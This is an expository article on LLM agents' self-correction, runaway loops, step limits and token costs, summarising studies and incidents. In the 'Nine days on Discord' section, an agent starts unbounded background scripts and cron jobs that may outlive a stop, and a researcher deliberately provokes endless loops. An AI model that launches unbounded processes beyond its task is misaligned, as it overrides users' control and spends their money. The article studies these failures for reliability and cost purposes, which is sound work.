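Llama-3.1-70B answered 89.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. With an initial accuracy of 60%, the same rates would have raised its accuracy by almost 11 points.

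The smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. Its first score is surprisingly low for grade-school mathematics. Zhang warns that the rules for extracting answers can affect the results, so some of this gain may come from better formatting.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and revision improved the average result on every test. Revision worked best on SAT problems, in which a model must set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the formula holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

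On other tasks, the corrections and the new errors nearly cancelled out. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and introduced errors in 9.3%. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other ways of using the same number of model calls, such as a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

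An agent may correct one mistake and keep another because tasks differ in what the model can check. The context already contains everything the model needs to find an error in a SAT solution by calculating, but no calculation can show whether a lab really tested three laptops. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that self-criticism can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and that it works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

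*AhaPro* (2026) reports that models correct an error more easily when told where it is. It also describes SCoRe, a method that trains models to correct themselves over several turns. None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of autumn 2026 or tests an agent that has already built several steps on its own false statement.

### The Mirror Loop

Most studies of self-correction stop after one or two revisions, while an agent may review its own work many times. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each revise an answer ten times, in 144 sequences across arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the sequences, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. In the other half, it also received one external check at the third iteration, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

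DeVilling mainly measured how much the text changed from one version to the next, using normalised edit distance. This is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. Without an external check, the average distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On arithmetic and code, where the answers could be checked, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

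After the external check, the amount of change between versions rebounded by 28%, from 0.148 at the second iteration to 0.190 at the fourth. DeVilling concludes that without outside information, a model criticizing its own answer approaches a fixed point where it rewrites the answer without improving it, and that even one check can interrupt this process.

The prompt may have caused much of the decline, because it told the models to improve their answers without adding new information. Someone editing a text under the same instruction would also run out of useful changes. DeVilling argues that the models were not simply settling on good answers, since wrong answers persisted. But the paper gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't judge how many answers were wrong or how many of those a better review could have corrected.

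Many of the sequences also never reached a fixed point. DeVilling counted a sequence as having levelled off if its average change over three iterations stayed below 0.05. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without an external check levelled off by this measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash sequences still changed by an average of 0.167 in the sixth and seventh iterations.

The rebound is weak evidence that the external check improved the answers, because it measures only how much the text changed. Any new sentence in the context might have caused the rebound, even an irrelevant or false one. In the Lockbox puzzle, false reports got GPT-4o out of loops even though they gave it almost no useful information. To show that the check mattered, DeVilling would need to compare it with an equally long but uninformative message and measure how many answers became correct.

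The study also has a single independent author, has not been peer reviewed and used small models from 2024. In *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, DeVilling acknowledges that larger models might behave differently and announces a companion study of conversations in which models reuse their own fabrications as evidence. The companion study would test hallucination loops more directly, because *The Mirror Loop* measured whether answers stopped changing and did not track whether a false statement led to new ones.

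## Why do some runs never stop?

Many agents have no fixed limit on the number of steps. The program keeps calling the model until the model produces a particular reply, and if it never does, the run can continue for as long as someone pays for it. In the Mirror Loop experiment, by contrast, every model stopped after ten revisions because the program was set to run only ten.

### Repeating a step and failing to stop

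Repeating a step and failing to stop are different problems, since an agent can do either without the other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) lists them separately in its taxonomy of 14 failures. Cemri and Pan collected 1,642 records of runs in which several agents worked together, and a language model labelled the failures. Needless repetition of a step made up 15.7% of the failures, and not knowing when to stop made up 12.4%. These are shares of all failures, not of runs. The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The percentages come from the October 2025 version of the paper, and *Maat* (2026) warns against mixing figures from different versions.

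The checklist of failures in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes an agent that misses the end of its task as causing "unnecessary loops", so one run can be labelled both as a missed ending and as a loop. The checklist also includes stopping too early.

Repeated steps are common even in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which tested agents on investigations, reports them in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found higher failure rates in runs with loops. The difference may be due to their narrower definition, which included only repeated calls that returned the same result.

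### An exit that depends on the model

In continuous mode, without a step limit, AutoGPT works roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    reply = call_model(context)
    if reply.command is "task_complete":
        stop
    result = execute(reply.command)
    add reply and result to context
```

The loop ends only when the model outputs a signal that the task is complete. Suppose the chance of this is 5% at every step. Runs then last 20 steps on average, and only about 0.6% of them go past 100. But suppose that in one run out of a hundred, the agent is waiting for a file that will never arrive, and the chance falls to 0.01% per step. These runs last 10,000 steps on average and account for more than 80% of all steps. A developer who tries the agent 20 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing such a run.

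With a bound, the program counts the steps itself:

```
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = call_model(context)
    if reply.command is "task_complete":
        stop
    result = execute(reply.command)
    add reply and result to context
tell the user that the agent reached its limit
```

The agent may still fail, but nothing the model writes can extend the run beyond 20 steps.

A bound doesn't help if the repetition happens outside it. In this version, another model call reviews the agent's answer:

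```
repeat:
    answer = run_agent(task, at most 20 steps)
    verdict = review(answer)
    if verdict is "good enough":
        stop
    add verdict to task
```

This code limits each run to 20 steps, but every rejection starts the agent again with a fresh count, so after 50 rejections it may have taken 1,000 steps. The program also needs a limit on the number of reviews, or a single step count that continues across all the agent's runs.

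A limit can also appear in an agent's settings without any code to enforce it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports such a defect in its developers' own system. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct, and according to the paper, the problem would have been revealed only by asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. The defect caused no losses because the system was only running a demonstration.

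### Infinite agentic loops

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call these failures infinite agentic loops and define one as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps "without an effective termination condition". A feedback path is a route by which an agent's output leads back to another call. Despite the name, such a loop may end after a few rounds, but it counts as a failure because nothing guarantees that it will end.

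Their main example comes from the open-source project bisheng. One of its functions calls a model from the company Moonshot and keeps calling it as long as the reply ends with a request for a tool. If the tool is a web search, the function adds the request to the message history and sends the history back to the model. It has no limit on the number of calls or on how long it runs.

The function's "break" command ends only the inner loop that goes through the tools requested in one reply, so it does not stop the run. If the model requests some other tool first, the function adds nothing to the history and sends the model the same text again. At a low temperature, the model will probably make the same request, so the program may repeat this step indefinitely.

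Popular frameworks for building agents, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, already offer limits on steps or turns. Developers can still leave these out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program. Hou and colleagues sorted the 68 failures they confirmed into six patterns:

| What repeats without an effective bound | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
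| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the processing again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

### Retries

The code in a project called LiteRAG asks the model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. Retrying works well when the failure happened by chance, but a model that never gets the format right could keep the loop going forever. Vicuna, for example, never produced AutoGPT's reply format correctly.

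A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. If the model returns neither a tool call nor text, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again. Each failed attempt adds another copy of this message to the context, so the next call is longer and costs more.

Even retries with a limit can multiply if no part of the program counts the total. If a web client tries each request up to five times, a tool runs the client up to five times, and the agent calls the tool up to five times, one failed action can lead to 125 requests.

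### Agents that call other agents

Some tools are agents, and they may be able to call the agent that called them. The laptop agent might call a price-checking agent, which might call the laptop agent back to find out which model to price. If each call starts a new run with its own step count, the calls can continue without either agent reaching its step limit. Calls back into an agent through a tool contributed to 17 of the 68 failures.

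Agents can also hand work to each other in a conversation. The frameworks let developers end the conversation when a message meets a condition, such as containing an agreed phrase. If a model writes the messages, stopping again depends on a model's output. For example, a writer agent may finish its draft and hand it to an editor agent, which suggests changes and hands it back, without either agent declaring the whole task finished.

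Agents that work in parallel can overspend even if they share a budget. Suppose five agents share $1, and each is about to make a call that costs 60 cents. If all five check the budget before any has paid, each finds enough money, and together they spend $3. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of mistake in a test program, and the agents exceeded their budget in all 30 runs. When a lock made each agent check the budget and reserve money for its call before the next could do so, the agents stayed within the budget in all 30 runs.

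### How IAL-Scan finds missing bounds

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses source code to find such loops before anyone runs the agent. It first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in a project, and the places where the project's code adds to a history. It also has rules for eight agent frameworks, because a framework can create a loop that isn't visible in the project's own code. For example, a developer might register a tool in one file, and the framework might call it from somewhere else.

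IAL-Scan then joins these parts into a graph, with arrows from each part to whatever can run next. It looks for paths that lead back to their starting point, and keeps a path if the agent can reach it and if the path includes a costly action or makes the history grow. Then it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub and found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 then examined unclear cases and filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six were loops with limits that IAL-Scan had not recognised, such as a framework's default maximum of three iterations.

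Precision can't show how common these loops are, because it is only the share of findings that are correct. The 47 projects make up 0.7% of those examined, but the true share could be much higher. IAL-Scan misses some failures, and its results vary between runs because GPT-5.5 doesn't always filter out the same candidates. Two further runs on the same candidates found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

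The researchers also checked alerts from two other AI-based methods and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. But they ran these methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285, so the total number of missed failures is unknown.

The reviewers confirmed a failure if they found no effective limit on a loop in the code, even if they never saw an agent run out of control. Some of these loops may always end after a few rounds in practice.

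Hou and colleagues also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. If the laptop agent had a limit of 1,000 steps, IAL-Scan would classify the loop as bounded, even if the agent used 990 of them on useless searches.

### Nine days on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* describes four attempts by a researcher to create endless loops with two agents, Ash and Flux, neither of which the researcher owned. Both agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and ran around the clock on separate virtual machines. Their software, OpenClaw, could start them without a message from a person, through either a regular background check or a cron job (a scheduled task).

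First, the researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently changed file, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The request included an end condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check to a file and to monitor that same file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to watch it, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources, but left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

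In another attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation without help.

Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote their report. Flux also created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

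The agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents during the exchange, so they weren't just repeating themselves. They were also following their instructions, which required them to end every message with a question and to answer every question. The case shows what can happen when a request has no end condition. Because the task could never be finished, the case is weak evidence that the agents couldn't recognise a finished task.

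The exchange was also slow, using fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a long run isn't necessarily expensive. The background scripts might not add to the token count, because a script can run without calling a model. They might also keep running after the agent is stopped, so a limit on the agent's steps may not cover them.

The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their worried owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. Still, people who can send an agent messages or documents may be able to provoke a real loop on purpose.

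### Runaway bills

Some runaway runs have cost a lot more. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes being billed just under $500 for an agent that reviewed the same data over and over. He had asked OpenAI's Codex to revive a project on a computer he used remotely, but he was travelling with a poor connection and didn't check on it. His account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran low, sometimes more than 20 times a day, and he had never set a limit on these purchases.

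Without automatic purchases, the agent would have had to stop when its credit ran out. Instead, using up each $5 only started another round, as reaching the 20-step limit did inside the review loop. Codex told Albergotti that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", but that explanation came from the model, so it doesn't establish what caused the loop.

A run can be expensive without looping. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports on Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, whose weekend of coding with Claude cost $1,000. His account refilled automatically in $1,000 steps, and he had no spending limit, though many of his employees did. He attributed some of his spending to agents drifting from the original task, which he said users can encourage by continuing the conversation.

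Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent from public discussions of software problems on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150 for a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the program looped while compacting its history. Khan chose projects partly because they had such complaints, so his collection shows that the problem recurs but not how often. The full collection has 110 entries, including related feature requests and known gaps. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. The group sizes are uncertain because two people who independently sorted the entries agreed only moderately.

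*SPOQ* (2026), a paper on a system of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 worth of tokens before anyone noticed. The developers estimate that ten or more such agents running in parallel could cost over $100 an hour.

A step limit can end a runaway run, but it doesn't cap spending, because some steps cost far more than others. Khan tested step and turn limits against a budget of about half a cent, and spending with an Anthropic model reached up to 1,395% of that budget. With a budget this small, a few long replies can cause a large overrun. Programs that tracked spending instead did better, but those that checked the total only after each call still allowed one call too many. To prevent this, a program has to estimate the maximum cost of each call beforehand and block the call if the remaining budget can't cover it.

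## How does cost grow with the number of steps?

An agent's program resends the whole context at every step, and the provider bills for all of it each time. If the laptop agent opens a long review at step 2 of a 50-step run, the user pays for the model to read that review 48 times. Later steps therefore cost more than earlier ones, even if they are no more difficult.

### Adding up the tokens

Suppose the first prompt has $s$ tokens, and each step adds $d$ tokens to the context, made up of the model's reply and the observation. The model reads $s$ tokens at the first step, $s + d$ at the second and $s + (n-1)d$ at step $n$. Over $n$ steps, the input is

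$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(s + (k-1)d\bigr) = ns + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows with the square of that number. In a long run, the second term makes up nearly the whole total.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the November 2025 list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table uses these prices for an agent that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step.

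| Steps | Input tokens | Price of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $0.42 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | $8.10 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | $31.20 |

Running ten times as many steps uses 74 times as many tokens. Output tokens add little to the bill because the provider charges the output rate for each one only once. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, its output over 50 steps costs about $0.38.

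The last 21 steps of the 50-step run use 65% of its input tokens. This matters when someone examines where an agent's money went. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on real software problems, used about two thirds of its tokens after its first substantive edit, as it reread files, inspected its changes and ran tests. Some of this checking may have been unnecessary, but it also came late in the run, when every step uses many tokens.

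One of their examples allows a rough check of the formula. Claude Code solved a problem in 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. It solved the same problem in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens with FlowPlan, a method in which the agent plans its change on a diagram of the function and then checks the edited code against the plan. The longer run had 2.9 times as many calls and used 5.1 times as many tokens, so token use grew faster than the number of calls but slower than its square, which would be 8.7 times. The formula gives both totals if the first prompt has about 20,000 tokens and each step adds about 1,400. This shows only that the formula gives plausible values, because two numbers can always be chosen to fit two runs and FlowPlan adds its own instructions to the prompt.

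### What caching changes

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of a text and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nashid and colleagues list $3.75 per million tokens for writing text to the cache and $0.30 for reading it back. At best, the user pays the higher price for the new text in each step and the lower price for everything before it.

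Caching then reduces the input price of the example from $0.42 to $0.12 for 10 steps, from $8.10 to $1.17 for 50 and from $31.20 to $3.82 for 100. The model still reads the same number of tokens, so the price still grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 multiplies the price by 3.3, and in longer runs that factor approaches four. From about 25 steps on, rereading old text, even at a tenth of the normal price, costs more than storing new text.

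Cached text is also the largest expense in practice. Sepidband and colleagues found that it made up 96% to 98% of Claude Code's tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) broke down the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software problems, and cached reads were the largest expense in every phase, from setup to cleanup. In one run traced step by step, the cost of cached reads rose steadily, with sudden peaks in total cost when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a script.

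Actual savings depend on how well a program uses the cache. According to El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, Lumer and colleagues tested caching with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that it reduced the cost of agent workloads by 41% to 80%. The ideal savings in the example are higher, at 71% to 88%, but they leave out the output, which caching doesn't make cheaper, and assume that the cache never expires. Anthropic's price for writing to the cache depends on how long the text stays there. If the cache expires while an agent waits for a slow test, storing the whole context again may add to the cost.

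### When the context stops growing

Once the context window is full, the program has to drop earlier text, so each later step reads about the same amount. Suppose the program in the example limits the context to 45,000 tokens, which the agent reaches at step 21, and then drops the oldest step whenever it adds a new one. A run of 100 steps reads 4.1 million tokens instead of 10.4 million, and a run of 200 steps reads 8.6 million instead of 40.8 million. Doubling the steps now roughly doubles the tokens, so growth is roughly linear.

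Limiting the history may still raise the bill, because caching covers only the opening text that the new prompt shares with the old one. When the program drops the oldest step, all the text after the fixed prompt moves forward, and the provider has to process it again at full price. Under these assumptions, the 100 steps cost about $9.90 with the limit and $3.82 with the full history, although the limit saves more than half of the tokens. A program can avoid most of this loss by dropping many old steps at once, so that it rebuilds the cache only occasionally.

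Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also makes growth linear, because the context keeps falling back to a similar size. But each summary requires another model call, and an agent may repeat work that the summary leaves out, as Qwen3-8B did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Sepidband and colleagues tested AgentDiet, which uses a second model to compress the agent's history. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced token use by 18% and 21% on two sets of Python problems, but with the larger Claude Sonnet 5, it made no statistically significant difference on any of the three sets tested.

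Even with Haiku, AgentDiet may not have saved money. On one of the Python sets, it avoided reading about a million cached tokens per problem, but average output rose from 16,800 tokens to 109,200. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, where an output token costs as much as 50 cached ones, the extra output would cost more than four times as much as the avoided reads. The actual difference depends on the price of the second model.

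### AutoGPT's price per task

AutoGPT in 2023 was close to the linear case because GPT-4's context window was small. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, written for the search company Jina AI, Xiao (2023) assumed that every step filled the 8,000-token window, with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 reply tokens, so each step cost $0.192 for the prompt and $0.096 for the reply, or $0.288 in total. Xiao thought that a small task commonly took 50 steps, which would cost $14.40.

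Xiao's arithmetic is right, but the estimate is probably somewhat high, because early steps don't fill the context window and Xiao's example reply has only about 120 words. With 200-token replies and the same prompts, the 50 steps would cost about $10. Xiao also gives no measurements to support the figure of 50 steps.

GPT-4's small context window made AutoGPT lose earlier information, but it also limited the cost. If the window had been large enough for the whole history, the 2.7 million tokens in the 50-step example would have cost $81.

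Xiao's main complaint was that the user paid this price again for every similar task. An agent that had found a Christmas recipe for $14.40 couldn't save its method, so a Thanksgiving recipe would cost another $14.40. Xiao also mentions users whose agents were still looping after a whole night. At about 10 seconds per GPT-4 call, an agent could take 2,880 steps in eight hours, which would cost about $830 at $0.288 per step.

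Agents now read far more text, but each token is much cheaper. GPT-4 cost $30 per million prompt tokens, ten times the price of new input to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a hundred times the price of cached input. According to Anthropic figures cited by El-Ramly, typical use of Claude Code costs about $13 per developer per active day, less than the price Xiao gives for one small task.

### Critics and additional agents

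A critic that reads the full context at every step doubles the input of the 50-step run from 2.7 million to 5.4 million tokens. If the critic's comments stay in the context and add 500 tokens per step, both models have more to read, and the total rises to 6.6 million. A critic that reads the context only every 25 steps, like the one in Google's Pokémon agent, adds less than 6% to the original 2.7 million. Total input still grows quadratically with the number of steps in all three cases.

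Dividing the work among several agents can make it cheaper. If five agents take ten steps each, they read 700,000 tokens in total, about a quarter of what one agent reads in 50 steps, because none of them reads the others' history. They lose some of this advantage if they have to explain their results to each other. El-Ramly warns that coordination can multiply what a group of agents spends without a matching gain in quality.

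Cost grows exponentially when agents can start further agents without limit. If every running agent starts one more at each step, the number of agents doubles each time, so one agent becomes 1,024 after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. Adding a fixed number of helpers that can't start their own only multiplies the cost by a constant factor.

### Eight models on 500 problems

Bai and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of what coding agents spend. They ran eight models in the OpenHands program on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with four runs per problem. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenHands resent the full, unshortened history at every step, as in the formula.

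On average, a problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input made up most of the tokens and most of the cost. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the "exponential growth of input tokens", but when an agent resends a history that grows by similar amounts at each step, total input grows quadratically. The difference is large in long runs. If the total in the worked example doubled every ten steps, starting from 140,000 tokens at step 10, it would reach about 72 million at step 100, compared with the actual total of 10.4 million.

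According to the paper's abstract, runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, while one of its charts shows a ratio of only about 2 between the most and least expensive run. Both can be true because the chart averages each model's per-problem ratios over all 500 problems, whereas the 30 is the most extreme case. A single problem with a ratio of 30 would raise a model's average by less than 0.06. A typical user can therefore expect a repeated run to cost perhaps twice as much, with a small chance of a much higher cost.

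Quadratic growth also means that these ratios overstate the differences in how many steps the agents took. In the worked example, a 72-step run uses twice as many tokens as a 50-step run, and a run of about 283 steps uses 30 times as many.

Runs that cost more were not reliably more accurate. For each problem, Bai and colleagues ranked a model's four runs from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files much more often. For the models that used the most tokens, such as Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. Some of these repeats were probably useful, since an agent may need to reread a file after changing it, but the count includes both useful and pointless repeats.

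Token use also depended heavily on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so the extra tokens didn't simply come from attempting harder problems.

The cost is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues asked the agents to inspect each problem and estimate their token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. Quadratic growth may contribute to the underestimates, because an agent that plans for 50 steps and takes 70 uses nearly twice the expected input. Experts' ratings of difficulty were only a rough guide to token use. Of the problems they expected to take a programmer more than an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens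 than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

### What a success costs

The price of a run leaves out the runs that fail. A better measure for comparing agents is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{mean cost per run}}{\text{success rate}}$$

If a run costs $2 and half of all runs succeed, each success costs $4 on average, because the user also pays for one failure. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this calculation for four agents. Each agent attempted the same ten tasks once. Each task was to find an input that crashes a program with a security flaw.

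| Agent | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Codex used GPT-5.5. The other three used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the differences between them come from the program around the model or from chance, which could matter a lot with ten tasks. A run with Cybench (here the agent, not the set of tasks) cost nearly six times as much as one with OpenCode, and a success cost more than eleven times as much. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off old history. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may discard useful context and benefit less from caching. That fits the $9.90 example, but they didn't test it separately.

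Two agents can have the same cost per success even if their costs per run and success rates are very different. Nashid and colleagues gave four coding agents 404 bugs that each required changes in several places. Claude Code fixed 93% of them at an average of about $2.01 per run, while Qwen Code fixed 27% at $0.59. Both come to $2.17 per fixed bug. Gemini CLI cost $3.05 per fixed bug and Codex $0.22. The Codex figure is less certain because Codex didn't record its token use, so the researchers reconstructed it from the text of its prompts and replies. If they counted the history only once when Codex had sent it many times, the real cost was higher.

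Cost per success also leaves out the damage that failed runs do. On average, the software failed 1.5 more tests after a run by Qwen Code than before it, and 2.1 more after a run by Gemini CLI. The formula also doesn't imply that enough runs will eventually complete a particular task. If the agent can't do the task, further runs only add to the cost.

### Why failed runs cost more

Failed runs usually use more tokens than successful ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, giving each release 50 software problems twice, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Solved problems took an average of 7.2 tool calls and 258,700 tokens. Unsolved ones took 12.95 calls and 697,700 tokens, or 1.8 times as many calls and 2.7 times as many tokens.

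The same experiment shows that an agent can become more expensive without a change in the model. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per problem and the latest about 668,000, but the share of problems solved did not improve significantly. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to a starting prompt that had grown by about 8% and runs that took 18% more turns. By the formula, these two changes would raise the input by only about 40%, not 70%, so the newer releases probably also added more text at each step.

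In Nashid and colleagues' experiment, failures cost more for all four agents:

| Agent | Successful run | Failed run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.26 |
| Codex | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.74 |
| Claude Code | $1.88 | $3.69 | 1.96 |
| Gemini CLI | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.42 |

For Gemini CLI, failed runs accounted for 88% of all spending. Failures would cost more even if no agent ever looped, so this figure doesn't show that the failed agents were looping. Ben Sghaier and colleagues do call it "a plausible explanation" that failing runs get trapped in fruitless cycles of editing, testing and reading.

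Failed runs use more tokens partly because a run ends once it succeeds, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or reaches a limit, as in the Lockbox trials. Suppose an agent tries a new and sensible idea at every step, each with a 5% chance of solving the problem, and must stop after 50 steps. It succeeds 92% of the time, after 16 steps on average. With the token counts from the worked example, a successful run reads about 470,000 tokens and a failed run 2.7 million, or 5.8 times as many. This gap is larger than any in the table, even though the agent never repeats itself.

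Harder tasks take longer and fail more often. The bugs that Nashid and colleagues' agents failed to fix tended to need more varied and scattered changes. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' experiment, 87.7% of the problems had the same result in both runs with a given release, so comparing solved with unsolved problems largely means comparing easier with harder ones.

Difficulty can't fully explain token use, however. On the 100 problems that all eight models in Bai and colleagues' study failed, GPT-5 used less than half a million tokens more than on the problems that all of them solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The problems were the same, so the models must have differed in how they behaved when they couldn't find a solution. Bai and colleagues think that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve and stop early.

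In Nashid and colleagues' records, this behaviour takes several forms. Gemini CLI often made one edit after another without testing. Three edits in a row made up 11.6% of all three-step sequences in its failed runs and 4.5% in its successful ones. Claude Code searched more and edited less when it failed. An agent can do either without repeating an action, so you need the record of its steps to tell whether a long, expensive run was a loop.

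## How did AutoGPT and similar agents do when tested?

The main tests of AutoGPT date from 2023 and used models that are now outdated, so they can't show how well agents work in 2026. Unlike the reviews from spring 2023, they used tasks with a known right answer. They show how AutoGPT performed on those tasks and whether its failures were mostly loops.

### Shopping and housework

In June 2023, Yang and colleagues ran AutoGPT's cycle with four models in two simulated environments. WebShop is an online shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent must fill one request, such as finding a two-pack of pink hair towels for under $20, and can search, click, go back and buy. It succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match. ALFWorld is the text-based household in which Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion. A typical task is to find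 a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the countertop.

Yang and colleagues used the first 50 WebShop requests, with a limit of 20 steps, and 134 ALFWorld games, with a limit of 35. For comparison, they also ran a small model in each environment, trained to imitate demonstrations. These models had higher limits of 100 steps in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld.

| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
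| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Small trained model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AutoGPT with GPT-4 beat the trained models. Its lead is large in ALFWorld, at about 24 games, but less than one request out of 50 in WebShop. The plain agents ran only once, at near-zero temperature, and another 50 requests might have given a different result. With only 50 requests, a measured success rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%.

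In 50 WebShop runs, GPT-4 bought the right item 12 times, the wrong item 22 times and nothing 16 times. At most 16 of its 38 failures can therefore have been runs that looped until the limit. Claude failed 43 times, and 41 of those failures were wrong purchases. Yang and colleagues point out that a real customer might prefer an agent that buys nothing to one that buys the wrong thing.

In ALFWorld, Claude completed 106 of the 134 games, which seems to mean that it declared them finished, but it did the task correctly in only 11. Stopping too early was a much bigger problem for it than failing to stop. GPT-4's figures are less reliable because its reported completion rate, success rate and precision contradict each other.

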